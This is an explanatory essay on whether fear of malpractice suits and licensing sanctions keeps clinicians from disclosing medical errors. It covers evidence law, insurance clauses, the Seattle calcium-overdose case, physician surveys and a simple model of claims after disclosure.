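# Fear of malpractice suits and licensing sanctions as a reason clinicians do not disclose medical errors

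## What an admission of error can cost a clinician

When a medical mistake injures a patient, the clinician responsible often does not disclose it. Banja's *Does Medical Error Disclosure Violate the Medical Malpractice Insurance Cooperation Clause?* quotes the American Medical Association's code of ethics, which requires a physician whose mistake may have caused a serious complication to give the patient all the facts needed to understand it, and not to let worry about legal liability get in the way. The usual explanation for not disclosing is that clinicians fear being sued or losing their licence. Allen Kachalia, a physician and lawyer who studied a disclosure scheme in Michigan, says in Insurance Journal's *Full Disclosure of Medical Errors Lowers Liability Costs, Study Finds* (2010) that clinicians expect more claims if they disclose every error, so they disclose less often than they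 should.

The explanation that clinicians do not disclose errors because they fear lawsuits and licensing sanctions assumes that an admission would harm them. In the United States, the kind and severity of that harm depend on the courts, the clinician's insurance policy and the state licensing board.

### A tenfold overdose

On 14 September 2010 a doctor at Seattle Children's Hospital told Kimberly Hiatt, a nurse who had worked there for 24 years, to give 140 milligrams of calcium chloride to a critically ill baby. According to Reader's Digest's *The Truth About What Happens*, Hiatt thought that each millilitre of the drug held 10 milligrams, so she drew up 14 millilitres. Each millilitre held 100 milligrams, and the baby received 1.4 grams, ten times the dose ordered. She wrote the time and the dose on the syringe and on the baby's name band. Around lunchtime another doctor noticed a spike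 in the baby's heart rate, a blood sample showed too much calcium, and Hiatt rechecked the calculation with another nurse. A colleague recalled, in a statement quoted by the Seattle television station KING 5, that Hiatt told the staff around her as soon as she saw the mistake. The baby died five days after the overdose.

Such slips are not unusual. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* examined 21 medication error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit and found six decimal errors, five of which produced a tenfold infusion rate.

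A medical error is a failure to carry out a plan of care correctly, or the choice of a wrong plan. In the Seattle case, the plan was sound but was carried out incorrectly. An error doesn't have to hurt anyone. In an example from *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a nurse hands one patient's pills to the man in the next bed, who sees that they are not his and does not take them.

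An adverse event is harm caused by medical care rather than by the patient's illness, whether or not anyone erred. AHRQ illustrates this with two cases from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, an early count of injuries in hospitals. In the first, a patient had a stroke during an examination of the heart's arteries that was justified and performed in the standard way, so the adverse event involved no error. In the second, a physician made only a limited examination of a man with rectal bleeding and reassured him while the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later the man had colon cancer that had spread to his liver. The physicians who reviewed his record thought a proper work-up might have caught the cancer while it was curable, and they attributed the harm to negligence, which is care below the standard expected of a competent practitioner. FSU College of Medicine's *Patient Safety Definitions*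 bases that standard on an average physician qualified to treat the patient, so a clinician can make a mistake without being negligent.

These categories are hard to apply in practice. AHRQ reports that even highly trained reviewers reading the same chart usually reach only moderate agreement on whether an adverse event occurred, and that they may also disagree about whether it was preventable. A clinician who has to talk to a family that afternoon must decide what to say before anyone has established what kind of event it was.

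Disclosure means telling the patient or family that an error occurred and what effect it had. Reporting means telling the hospital, a regulator or a safety database. When Hiatt spoke up in the intensive care unit, she was starting to report the error; disclosure would require somebody to tell the parents. At University of Utah Health, for instance, a patient safety office pools staff reports, looks for trends and advises the hospital's leadership on what to change, but this process doesn't inform the person who was hurt. Some guidance uses "open disclosure" more broadly. *Recognition of medical error* quotes a handbook from New South Wales, Australia, that calls for an open conversation after any harm, including harm from the illness itself.

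### How a claim proceeds

A family in this position that wants compensation must first learn, or at least suspect, that care went wrong, and an admission is only one way to find out. The Independent's *Family claims their toddler died after hospital staff misread medication* describes a Florida suit filed in November 2025 over another alleged tenfold overdose. According to the complaint, a doctor entered 15 millimoles of potassium phosphate instead of the intended 1.5, the ordering system flagged the dose as excessive, and pharmacists and supervisors let it through. The two-year-old boy died about two weeks later. The hospital declined to comment on the allegations, citing privacy. His mother says that whenever she asked what had happened, staff told her vaguely that they did not know. If she is right, she sued without anyone having admitted an error.

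The plaintiff then needs a lawyer, who in the United States usually works for a contingency fee, a share of the money paid only if the client wins or settles. Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* that this makes lawyers selective, because a weak case is likely to leave them unpaid. The complaint must then set out four elements, which LSU Law Center's *Medical Malpractice Claims* lists as duty, breach, causation and damages. If any is missing, the defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the suit.

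Duty means that the clinician had a professional responsibility to the patient. Nobody would contest this in an intensive care unit, and courts have found a duty where there was much less contact. Attaluri and colleagues cite a physician held liable for a death after advising the patient's mother by telephone.

Breach means the care fell below the standard. Each side normally hires its own expert witness to argue whether it did. Some mistakes, such as leaving a sponge inside a patient after surgery, are proof enough without an expert. Giving ten times the ordered dose is nearly as clear a breach.

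The main dispute in the Seattle case would have been over causation. The family would have to show that the baby would not have died without the overdose, or at least that the overdose was a substantial factor in the death, and that a careful clinician could have foreseen such a result. But the baby was already critically ill, and *Nurse kills herself after medical error* (2011), a trade-press account, attributes the death only "in part" to complications from the calcium. A defence lawyer could concede the overdose and still dispute causation on that basis. Doubt about causation does not always defeat a claim. In a case that *Physician and Pharmacist Liability* recounts, a cardiologist prescribed three times the typical dose of a heart drug to an 82-year-old man, who had a stroke four hours after his first tablets and died 18 months later. Experts traced the stroke to low blood pressure.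 The jury awarded $1 million, $750,000 against the physician and the rest against the pharmacist.

Damages are money paid to compensate for an injury. They cover medical bills, other financial losses, and pain and suffering. Some states cap the amount for pain and suffering. California's cap for cases involving a death was $500,000 in 2023 and rises in steps to $1 million by 2033.

After filing, the two sides enter discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence. The family's lawyers obtain the whole medical record and the billing records, send the defendants written questions, and then question them under oath in a deposition. They can also obtain private messages about the case. The conclusions of the hospital's peer-review committee and a defendant's conversations with a lawyer stay protected. Most cases settle before trial, often because a trial would cost the defence more than the settlement.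 At trial, the family must persuade a jury that negligence is more likely than not.

About one clinician in three is sued at some point in their career, according to an American Medical Association figure cited in StatPearls, an online clinical reference. StatPearls also reports that physicians win about eight in ten malpractice trials. That win rate is less reassuring for a clinician who has admitted an error. Insurers have good reason to settle cases they expect to lose, so the cases that reach trial are probably the ones with better defences.

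### The clinician's own words

Courts generally refuse hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it asserts. But under Rule 801(d)(2) in the House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2025), a statement is not hearsay if one side offers it against the opposing party who made it. The rule also covers an employee's statement about a matter within the job when it is offered against the employer, so a nurse's words at the bedside can be used against both her and her hospital. Most malpractice suits are brought in state courts, which have their own rules, but these are often close copies of the federal ones. North Carolina's rule, which the UNC School of Government reproduces, is nearly identical on this point. The traditional justification is that in an adversarial trial people can fairly be left to explain what they said.

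According to teaching notes from Indiana University, a party cannot use the rule to introduce his own statements. The family could use it to introduce a clinician's admission to the parents, "I gave ten times too much", but the clinician could not use it to introduce an assurance to them that "we did everything properly". If the family quotes a statement selectively, Rule 106 allows the clinician to insist on the rest of it where fairness requires.

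Three other federal rules exclude related evidence: offers to compromise a disputed claim and statements made while negotiating one (Rule 408), offers to pay medical expenses (Rule 409), and the fact that a defendant has insurance (Rule 411). They give little protection to an honest conversation on the day of the injury, because there is ordinarily no disputed claim yet and Rule 409 covers the offer of payment but not the explanation that comes with it. If a doctor said "we will pay for the extra days in intensive care, because I ordered the wrong dose", a judge would exclude the offer to pay but could admit the statement about the dose.

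An admission can be admissible without deciding the case. An admission about the dose is evidence of breach, but the clinician may still contest causation and damages. Its weight also depends on what other evidence the family's lawyers can find. In the Seattle case, the dose was written on the syringe and the blood test confirmed it, so a confession would have added little to the proof. An admission does far more damage as evidence when only the clinician knows what happened, and in those cases it is also easiest to stay silent.

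### What insurance covers

Most of the money at stake in a claim is the insurer's. According to StatPearls, malpractice policies are meant to cover judgments, attorney fees and court costs. The insurer normally chooses and pays the defence lawyer, but clinicians who prefer a personal lawyer must pay for one. A "claims-made" policy covers only claims brought while it is in force, so a doctor who changes insurers must buy an extension, known as tail cover, for earlier treatment. Policies for clinical work also exclude suits against a doctor as the director of a facility. The sources disagree on punitive damages, which courts award to punish. StatPearls counts them among the risks that insurance mitigates, while Attaluri and colleagues write that the law forbids insurers to pay them. State law varies, so neither statement can be relied on as a general rule.

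The cooperation clause is the gap in malpractice coverage that matters most for disclosure. Many policies forbid the insured to "admit any liability" without the company's written consent, except at the insured's own cost. Read literally, this means a doctor who tells a family the truth about an error may have to pay the damages alone. Some people in hospitals read it that way. After Banja published an article urging clinicians to admit errors and ask forgiveness, a senior medical administrator replied that an admission usually voids coverage for the claim.

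Banja searched for cases in which an insurer had successfully refused cover to a professional because of a truthful disclosure, and found none. The refusals that courts upheld involved much worse conduct towards the insurer. One driver signed a confession after a hit-and-run and did not tell his insurer about the accident, which it discovered only when the victim sued about five months later. An architect admitted wrongdoing in court the day before his trial, against his insurer's wishes, and declared bankruptcy after the court awarded his client $160,000. Banja also argues that a court might not enforce the clause against a doctor whose ethical code required the disclosure.

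This is good evidence that the danger is smaller than the administrator believed. It doesn't prove that there is no danger, because a refusal that nobody takes to court leaves no reported case. The belief may also matter more than the case law in explaining why clinicians stay silent. Relias Media's *Insurer sees good results from disclosure, apologies* describes Copic, a Denver insurer that in 2001 began urging its physicians to disclose errors and met resistance from doctors whom earlier advisers had told never to admit anything.

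### The licensing board

A patient can also complain to the state board that licenses the clinician, whether or not they also sue. MSD Manuals' *Medical Malpractice* notes that a complaint is free to file and that the board, after investigating, can reprimand or fine the clinician, or suspend or revoke their license. A malpractice claim can also reach the board indirectly, because an insurer that pays on a clinician's behalf must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that boards and hospitals consult. Criminal charges are possible but unlikely. KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error* treats the nurse's prosecution as remarkable because even deadly errors almost never reach a criminal court.

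Hiatt lost her job, and the state's Nursing Commission investigated her. She died by suicide in April 2011, and the commission then closed its investigation. TheBlaze's *Nurse commits suicide after accidentally giving baby fatal overdose* (2011) reports that the overdose had devastated her and that the investigation and dismissal hastened her depression, though nobody can separate their effect from that of her grief over the child.

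### Four different costs

Money is the cost of a malpractice suit that people mention first and that insurance covers best. Insurance does less for stress, and it cannot give back the months between filing and settlement. According to StatPearls, preparing for trial is a heavy burden even for physicians who win, and Attaluri and colleagues list lost clinical time and distress among the ordinary effects of a suit.

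A malpractice payment can leave a clinician with a permanent record. Attaluri and colleagues explain that any payment made on an individual's behalf goes into the National Practitioner Data Bank, whatever its size and whatever the merit of the claim. A settlement made only to save legal fees therefore leaves the same kind of entry as one for gross carelessness. Unless the policy contains a consent-to-settle clause, the insurer can settle without asking the clinician, and it may do so because settling is the cheapest option for the company.

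Finally, an admission can threaten a clinician's right to practise. A board can restrict that right, and an employer can dismiss the clinician, leaving them with nowhere to use it. A suspension stops the clinician's work temporarily, and a revocation can end a career.

The main reforms address different consequences of admitting an error. An apology law, which keeps some or all of a clinician's apology out of evidence, tries to reduce the financial loss by removing one piece of the patient's proof. A communication-and-resolution programme, in which a hospital discloses harm, investigates it and offers compensation where care was substandard, aims to reduce time and stress as well as financial loss. *Nurturing a Culture of Patient Safety*, by Boothman, Imhoff and Campbell, reports that claims, processing times, defence costs and average settlements fell after the University of Michigan adopted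 such a programme. No-fault compensation, which pays injured patients without proof of negligence, tries to remove the lawsuit, and with it the damages, the litigation and the malpractice payment on the clinician's record. A regulator still decides whether the clinician can practise.

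## What physician surveys show about fear of lawsuits and silence

Researchers have used two kinds of surveys to study whether fear of lawsuits keeps physicians from disclosing errors. Some asked physicians why they had kept quiet about an error, and a substantial minority said they feared a lawsuit. Others measured legal risk and willingness to disclose separately, and mostly found that physicians at greater legal risk were no less willing to disclose. The main surveys of both kinds date from 2009 or earlier.

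### The reasons physicians give

Nearly 20% of the physicians who responded to a large American survey said that within the past year they had not fully disclosed a mistake to a patient because they feared a malpractice suit. The Center for Survey Research at the University of Massachusetts, Boston, sent the questionnaire to 3,500 physicians in seven specialties in May 2009, and 1,891 completed it. Lisa Iezzoni of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues wanted to know how closely physicians follow the Charter on Medical Professionalism, a code of ethics that calls for honesty with patients. They published the results in *Health Affairs* in 2012, and KFF Health News' *Study: Some Physicians Not Always Honest With Patients* describes them.

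The same physicians were less committed to disclosing errors than to honesty in general. *Some doctors shield whole truth from patients, survey shows* (O'Reilly, 2012) reports that 82.8% completely agreed that a physician should never tell a patient something untrue, but only 65.9% completely agreed that physicians should disclose all significant errors to the patients affected. So at least one respondent in six completely agreed with the first statement but not the second.

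The 20% figure is hard to interpret because the question asked about an act and its motive together. Physicians who hid an error out of shame, disclosed every error, or made none that year should all have answered no. A retired surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel wrote in Physician's Weekly that he did not believe the other 80% had either gone a whole year without a mistake or disclosed every one, and he concluded that they had lied. Estimating how much silence comes from fear requires knowing how many physicians made a harmful error that year, how many of those withheld it, and how many of those did so for legal reasons. Iezzoni's question provides only the last number, as a share of all physicians, including any who had nothing to disclose.

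Iezzoni and her colleagues thought that their estimates were probably too low, because people tend to give answers that others would approve of, even in an anonymous survey. That bias affects the count of physicians who withheld something, but correcting for it would not show why they did, since the question offered no motive other than fear of a lawsuit. Brophy (2012), in *Exploring Physicians' Attitudes about and Behavior in Communicating with Patients*, makes the related criticism that Iezzoni and her colleagues designed their questions to find departures from professional norms, and that a different study would have to find out why physicians depart from them. She adds that hiding information for fear of litigation is ethically different from hiding it to spare a patient distress.

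Physicians also cite malpractice when asked about the profession as a whole. After a 1999 Institute of Medicine report attributed up to 98,000 American deaths a year to preventable errors, researchers at the University of Colorado mailed a survey to 1,000 physicians in Colorado and another 1,000 nationwide. Almost all respondents regarded fear of malpractice as a barrier to reporting errors, according to California Healthline's *Doctors Believe Fear of Malpractice Lawsuits Is Deterrent to Medical Error Reporting*. This is weak evidence about silence towards patients, because the survey question concerned reporting rather than disclosure, and a doctor can believe that colleagues are afraid without ever having withheld anything. Since almost all respondents held this belief, it also can't be used to distinguish physicians who speak up from those who don't.

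Doctors are more divided when asked about their own conduct. *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, a survey of 276 doctors in North Malaysia, asked whether they might be less likely to disclose a serious error if they thought they could be sued. About 35% agreed, 33% were unsure and 32% disagreed.

Focus groups give a better idea of how this fear affects physicians. Thomas Gallagher, a physician at the University of Washington, and his colleagues held group discussions with 52 patients and 46 physicians. In the university's *Doctors should consider providing more information to patients about medical errors* (2003), Gallagher says doctors wanted to apologise "as one person to another" but worried that an apology would create additional legal liability. Their hospitals sometimes made this worse by telling them to disclose the error without implying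 blame. These physicians described a fear of using particular words, which could still allow them to tell the patient something.

In a more recent survey, emergency clinicians feared harming a patient more than being sued. From January to September 2020, Ostrovsky, Novack and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives of Emergency Clinicians About Medical Errors Resulting in Patient Harm*, surveyed emergency physicians and other advanced clinicians who work alongside them in hospitals across Massachusetts. More than three-quarters of each group responded, 1,122 people according to the paper's table. They rated how strongly they agreed, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), that in daily practice they feared making a mistake that would harm a patient, and that they feared making one that would lead to a suit against them. The fear of harm averaged 4.40 and the fear of a suit 3.40, slightly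 below the midpoint of the scale. The fear of harm was higher for both men and women, for both physicians and non-physicians, and at every level of experience.

Ostrovsky and colleagues studied why emergency clinicians order too many tests and did not ask about disclosure, so their result cannot show that fear of a suit has little to do with silence. A clinician who has already hurt a patient can no longer prevent the harm, and may then think mainly about a lawsuit. But fear of a suit and fear of harming a patient were also correlated (r = 0.53), so some of what physicians describe as fear of a suit may be dread of having injured someone.

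### Legal risk as a predictor of disclosure

If the threat of litigation keeps physicians quiet, physicians who face less of it should be more open. Comparing Canada with the United States is one way to check. Both countries require proof of fault for compensation, but Canadian lawyers rarely work for a contingency fee and Canadian courts rarely award punitive damages. Patients sue Canadian physicians about one-fourth as often as American ones, according to AHRQ's *Studies reveal that error disclosure is similar among American and Canadian doctors*, or one-fifth as often, according to American Medical News' *Medical errors* (2006). Canadian physicians also pay much lower insurance premiums.

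Gallagher, Waterman, Garbutt and colleagues (2006), in *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients*, mailed a questionnaire to physicians in both countries and received 2,637 replies, a response rate of 62.9%. Of these, 1,404 came from Canada and 1,233 from Missouri and Washington. The American Medical Association classed both states at the time as being in a malpractice crisis, so the American respondents had particular reason to worry about lawsuits.

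The American and Canadian physicians gave similar answers. Across the whole sample, 98% endorsed disclosing serious errors to patients and 78% endorsed disclosing minor ones, while 74% expected a conversation about a serious error to be very difficult. 58% had told a patient about a serious error, and 85% of those were satisfied with how it went. Among surgeons, American Medical News reports, 66% of the Americans and 65% of the Canadians had disclosed an error to a patient. This comparison deserves more attention than the attitudes because it concerns what surgeons said they had done. The similar rates would be surprising if the fourfold difference in lawsuits between the two countries had a large effect on whether surgeons tell patients anything at all.

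Gallagher and colleagues also looked for the characteristics of individual physicians that went with stronger support for disclosing serious errors. Physicians' own estimates of the probability of a lawsuit did not. Four other things did, and the paper reports each as an odds ratio. Odds are the number of people who have some characteristic divided by the number who lack it, and an odds ratio compares the odds in two groups. The odds ratios were:

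| Characteristic | Odds ratio for higher support |
|---|---|
| Believes disclosure makes patients less likely to sue | 1.58 |
| Does not work in private practice | 1.47 |
| Is Canadian | 1.43 |
| Is a surgeon | 1.26 |

These differences are modest. If, for illustration, 60 of every 100 American physicians strongly supported disclosure, their odds of strong support would be 60 to 40, or 1.5. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 1.43 gives 2.15, which means that about 68 of every 100 otherwise similar Canadian physicians would strongly support it. Since 98% of the sample endorsed disclosing serious errors, the analysis can only have distinguished stronger support from weaker support.

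The Canadian result partly conflicts with the paper's main conclusion. After the analysis adjusted for other characteristics, Canadian physicians, who face fewer lawsuits, were somewhat more favourable to disclosure, as the fear explanation predicts. Gallagher nonetheless put more weight on the overall similarity between the two countries. He told American Medical News that the attitudes may come "much more strongly from the culture of medicine than from the external malpractice environment". This seems a fair reading, since a fourfold difference in lawsuits accompanied a difference of perhaps eight points in strong support for disclosure. It would not be fair if "more strongly" were taken to mean that the law has no effect.

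A year later Lauris Kaldjian, a physician and bioethicist at the University of Iowa, and his colleagues tested a different measure of legal exposure, whether a physician had already been through malpractice litigation. They surveyed 538 faculty physicians, residents and medical students at American academic medical centres. *Hypothetical errors easier to 'confess' than real ones* (2007) reports that physicians who had been through litigation were no less inclined to disclose errors than those who had not. Physicians with more years of training and practice were more willing to disclose them.

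The absence of any effect of past lawsuits on physicians' silence counts against the fear explanation, but not decisively. Physicians who have been sued may have learned that they can survive it, while those who have not can still fear ruin. The Massachusetts survey is consistent with this. Emergency clinicians with 15 or more years of experience had had far more time to be sued than those with less than five years, yet they scored 0.72 points lower on fear of a suit after adjustment for other characteristics.

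Kaldjian's respondents also worked in settings where support for disclosure is unusually high. In Iezzoni's national survey, 78.1% of physicians in universities or medical centres completely agreed that physicians should disclose all serious errors, compared with 60.5% of those in solo or two-person practices (American College of Physicians, *Not all doctors fully disclose errors, pharma ties, bad prognoses, survey finds*, 2012). Gallagher's odds ratio for work outside private practice is consistent with this difference. A physician at a teaching hospital probably has a risk manager to call and an employer to share the blame, while a physician practising alone may have neither. If fear of lawsuits keeps any physicians silent, it could well be those practising alone, whom a survey of academic centres leaves out.

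### What physicians would tell the patient

The comparisons so far treat disclosure as a yes-or-no choice. *Choosing your words carefully* (2006), a companion paper from Gallagher's survey, looked at what physicians would say. Each physician read one of four short descriptions of a serious error, two written for surgeons and two for other specialists. In each pair, the patient would probably notice one error but not the other. The noticeable surgical error was a sponge left inside the patient. The less noticeable one was an internal injury that a surgeon caused because they were unfamiliar with a new surgical tool. The physicians then chose what they would say from a set of scripted statements.

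*Physicians More Likely to Disclose Medical Errors That Would Be Apparent* (Infection Control Today, 2006) reports that 65% of physicians surveyed would definitely disclose the error they were asked about, 29% probably would, 4% would do so only if the patient asked, and 1% definitely would not. Few would stay silent, but many would tell the patient only part of what happened. Fifty-six percent chose a statement that mentioned the harm but not an error, and only 42% would say explicitly that an error had occurred. Nineteen percent would volunteer nothing about its cause, and 63% would give no specific information about how to prevent it from happening again.

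Surgeons were more likely than other physicians to say that they would definitely disclose an error (81% against 54%), but only 19% of them would explicitly tell the patient that an error had occurred, against 58% of medical specialists. General surgeons were also among the strongest supporters of disclosure in Iezzoni's survey. Surgeons can therefore look like the most open physicians in a questionnaire about principles, even though their patients might not learn that anyone had made a mistake.

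MDedge's *Physicians often unsure how to disclose medical errors* reported Gallagher's preliminary results on how physicians would tell a patient about a tenfold overdose of insulin, an error of the same size as the one in Seattle. Fifty-four percent would say, "You received 100 units rather than your usual 10 units of insulin." Another 36% preferred to say that the patient had received more insulin than needed, and 11% would give no details unless the patient asked. For the apology, 54% chose "I am sorry about what happened", and 43% chose to say they were sorry that "this error" had harmed the patient.

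In court, a statement about the dose is evidence of breach, but "I am sorry about what happened" is not an admission about the standard of care. A physician who feared a lawsuit and also felt bound to be honest could reasonably choose that kind of sentence, and would then report having disclosed the error. In Gallagher's survey, 66% of surgeons in one country and 65% in the other said they had disclosed an error to a patient, and many of those conversations may have been of this sort. Canadian respondents said they would give more information than American ones, so the difference in legal systems may affect what physicians tell patients more than whether they have the conversation.

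Clinicians may use vague language for reasons other than fear. Sattar, Johnson and Lawton (2020), in *The views and experiences of patients and health‐care professionals*, reviewed 15 interview and focus-group studies from seven countries, whose participants included 829 health professionals. The barriers to disclosure they identified included avoiding litigation, a culture of blame, inconsistent guidance and not knowing how to hold the conversation. Some professionals withheld information because they thought it would cause needless anxiety. One physician said "you have to be a spin doctor all the time", but presented this as a way to help patients. PSNet, a patient-safety site run by AHRQ, summarises focus groups in which clinicians described a hypothetical error in ways that did not always make clear that it had caused the harm. The focus-group researchers proposed that a statement should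 count as disclosure only if it gives the patient enough information to make that connection.

Comparing noticeable and hidden errors gives a better clue to motive, and the pattern looks like self-protection. When the patient would probably notice the error, 81% of physicians in the Gallagher survey would definitely disclose it and 51% would mention an error explicitly. When the patient would probably not notice, the figures fell to 50% and 32%. Severity doesn't account for the drop, since the physicians agreed that all the scenarios described serious errors. Nor does concern for the patient, because people with hidden injuries need an explanation just as much. But the risk to the physician does differ. A physician who doesn't disclose a sponge left inside a patient will probably have to explain both the error and the failure to disclose it later, whereas an internal injury from an unfamiliar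 tool may never come to light.

It need not be protection from lawsuits, though. The hidden surgical error was also the more embarrassing one for the surgeon, who had used a tool without knowing it well enough. Garavalia (2021), in *Do Harm Severity and Incident Apparentness Influence Physicians’ Willingness to Disclose*, repeated the comparison with physicians in Minnesota between November 2017 and February 2018, using separate questionnaires for medical errors and for adverse events, which need not involve an error. Her statistical model gave these probabilities that a physician would be highly likely to disclose:

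| How apparent the event was to the patient | Medical error | Adverse event |
|---|---|---|
| Not readily apparent | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Somewhat apparent | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Readily apparent | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The probability of disclosure rose just as steeply for adverse events as for errors. If physicians kept quiet about hidden events only because admitting fault would help a plaintiff, the rise should be smaller for adverse events, which may involve no fault. Some legal worry could remain, since patients do sue over bad outcomes that were nobody's fault. But a simpler explanation for both increases would be that many physicians raise an unpleasant subject when they expect the patient to raise it anyway. Garavalia also found that physicians were likely to disclose whatever the malpractice risk. Only 292 of the physicians she approached (18%) responded, and those who answer a long questionnaire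 about disclosure may well be the ones who approve of it.

### How physicians can report a fear that predicts so little

In *Physicians' Fears of Malpractice Lawsuits are Not Assuaged by Tort Reforms*, Carrier, Reschovsky and colleagues (2010) compared physicians' worry about malpractice across American states with more objective measures of risk, such as insurance premiums and legal reforms. Physicians were very worried even in states where the objective risk was low. If this holds in general, comparing high-risk and low-risk places is a poor way to learn how fear affects disclosure, because physicians in both are afraid. Canadian and American surgeons, for example, might be equally afraid of lawsuits and equally silent about errors, even though the Canadians face a much lower risk. Reducing the number of lawsuits would then have little effect on disclosure, at least until physicians noticed.

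This defense only partly works, because Gallagher and colleagues also asked physicians to estimate the chance of a lawsuit, and those estimates were not associated with support for disclosure either. An estimate of probability doesn't measure fear, since people who know the accident statistics can still be terrified of flying. But it is closer to what the physician believes than an insurance premium is.

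A better reason that estimate might fail to predict anything is that it measures the overall risk of a suit, while a physician deciding whether to speak should care about how much speaking changes that risk. A physician who thinks there is a 40% chance of a suit whether or not she tells the family gains no legal protection from silence. One who thinks the chance is 5% if he says nothing and 15% if he discloses has a legal reason to keep quiet, even though his risk is lower. The belief that disclosure makes patients less likely to sue comes much closer to measuring this difference, and it had the largest odds ratio of the four, 1.58. So the survey that people cite against the fear explanation gives some support to a more careful version of it, in which physicians stay silent when they think disclosure would raise their risk. The causation could run the other way, since physicians who already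 favour disclosure have a motive to believe that it is safe. Testing that belief requires claims records.

The same survey suggests that fear of lawsuits is not the whole explanation. Two-thirds of respondents (66%) agreed that disclosing a serious error reduces malpractice risk, so they believed they had a legal reason to disclose. Yet 74% of respondents expected disclosure to be very difficult, which means at least four in ten held both views. Something other than the prospect of a suit must have made the conversation hard for many of them.

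In *Hypothetical errors easier to 'confess' than real ones*, Kaldjian offers a possible explanation: physicians come to a patient as healers and find it hard to accept, let alone admit, that they have done harm. He and his colleagues had earlier reviewed the literature on disclosure and identified 91 factors that might affect it, according to *Malpractice fear only one barrier to disclosing errors* (2006). He thinks personal and altruistic factors may matter more than malpractice. *Most physicians still don't disclose errors* (2007) reports that physicians in his survey worried about patients' reactions, professional discipline, loss of reputation and blame from colleagues. It also cites a study of 3,100 American and Canadian physicians in which only 18% had received any training in disclosing errors and 86% were interested in it.

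Physicians feel the fear of a lawsuit, worry about the department head and shame together, and may not know which of them determined whether they disclosed an error. The lawsuit is the easiest reason to give a researcher because it places the problem in the legal system and colleagues will sympathize. Shame is much harder to admit, even on an anonymous form. Some physicians who blamed lawsuits may therefore have been giving an excuse, quite possibly one they believed. The surveys do not show how many did so, and it would be a mistake to assume that most did.

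Researchers have hardly measured fear of licensing sanctions, the other half of the usual explanation. Iezzoni's question mentioned only lawsuits, as did the Massachusetts one. Kaldjian's list of worries includes professional discipline, but the published summary gives no figure for it.

Questions about hypothetical errors also have a weakness, because physicians may not do what they say they would. Kaldjian and his colleagues asked faculty and resident physicians about a doctor who overlooks a patient's recorded allergy and orders the antibiotic that triggers it. Of those surveyed, 97% said they would tell the patient if the drug caused an itchy rash, and 93% if it caused a severe reaction and a heart attack. But only 41% reported ever having disclosed a minor error of their own, and 5% a major one. Nineteen percent acknowledged hiding a minor error and 4% a major one.

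Most of the gap between 93% and 5% probably reflects how few physicians recalled causing a death or disability. Comparing disclosed and hidden errors is more informative. About twice as many physicians had disclosed a minor error as had hidden one. For major errors the two groups were nearly the same size, even though almost all respondents said they would disclose a hypothetical error. The numbers are small, a physician could belong to both groups, and both figures depend on what physicians remembered and were willing to report. Kaldjian thought it fair to assume that every physician has made at least a minor error. If so, many respondents had forgotten theirs or preferred not to mention them.

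A written scenario also tells the physician that an error occurred and that it caused the harm. On a ward, this is often in doubt, and the physician has to judge it. Fear could sway that judgement without the physician noticing, by making "a known complication" seem the more accurate description. A survey that asks "would you disclose this error?" cannot detect this effect.

Comparing Canada with the United States could overstate or understate the effect of lawsuits on disclosure. The two countries also differ in how they pay for care and in many other ways, and any of these differences might explain why Canadians were slightly more favourable to disclosure. Something in Canadian practice might also discourage disclosure and hide a larger benefit from having fewer lawsuits. A sharper comparison would include a country where injured patients generally do not sue, such as New Zealand, which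 took part in a five-country survey of physicians in 2000.

To settle the matter, a study would need to start from known harmful errors, find out what each patient heard, and ask each physician beforehand how much they fear a suit. None of these surveys did that. They do make it unlikely that physicians would talk freely if the threat of lawsuits were removed. They are still consistent with a weaker explanation, in which fear of a lawsuit stops some physicians from speaking and leads many more to leave out the word "error".

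### The age of the data

Gallagher's two papers are now twenty years old, Kaldjian's survey is nineteen, and Iezzoni's respondents answered their questionnaire seventeen years ago, so attitudes may have changed. Howard Brody, a medical ethicist whom O'Reilly interviewed in 2012, thought the profession was already leaving behind a culture in which doctors routinely kept bad news and legal trouble from patients. He thought the same survey a decade earlier would have found more physicians willing to lie. If he was right, the 20% figure should not be quoted as describing physicians today.

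Newer work has not replaced these surveys. The Minnesota questionnaire of 2017–18 had few respondents, and the Massachusetts one of 2020 did not ask about disclosure. *Recognition of medical error*, a 2025 review, still draws on Kaldjian's study of 538 participants when it discusses how physicians disclose. Some recent research has turned to nurses. In *Breaking the Silence*, a 2025 survey of nurses in Saudi Arabia, the psychological barrier with the highest average score was fear of losing the patient's trust, which would be just as strong a reason for silence in a country with no malpractice suits.

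## Whether telling the patient raises or lowers the chance of a claim

Two-thirds of the physicians in Gallagher's survey thought that disclosing a serious error makes a lawsuit less likely. Others worry that an admission hands the patient a "blank check", as Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) note in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*. Each view could be right about some errors, because disclosure has two effects that pull in opposite directions:

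Expected claims = injured patients × share who learn of the error × share of those who claim

A malpractice claim here means any demand for money, whether or not it becomes a lawsuit. Disclosure increases the number of patients who know about an error, since some would never have found out otherwise. But patients who know may be less likely to claim if they heard the truth from their doctor than if they discovered it themselves.

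Whether telling patients reduces claims depends partly on how many would have found out anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that errors injure 100 patients. If nobody tells them, 20 find out anyway and 30% of those 20 claim, which makes 6 claims. If the hospital tells all 100, the number of claims falls only if the share of informed patients who claim drops from 30% to below 6%. But if 80 would have found out anyway, there would be 24 claims without disclosure, and the share would only have to drop below 24%.

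In both versions the break-even point is the share of all injured patients, including those who never learn of the error, who file a claim under the existing practice. Researchers can estimate that share without knowing what anyone told the patients.

The same reasoning applies to a single error. If the error is noticeable, such as the sponge in Gallagher's survey, telling the patient adds little to the chance that they learn of it and can only lower the chance that they make a claim once they know. Telling the patient about a hidden error creates a risk of a claim where there was almost none.

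The formula covers the number of claims but not the size of a typical payment, which disclosure could also change. It also leaves out patients who claim after a bad outcome that involved no error. A convincing explanation might persuade some of them not to claim, which would save money even if every patient injured by an error became more likely to sue.

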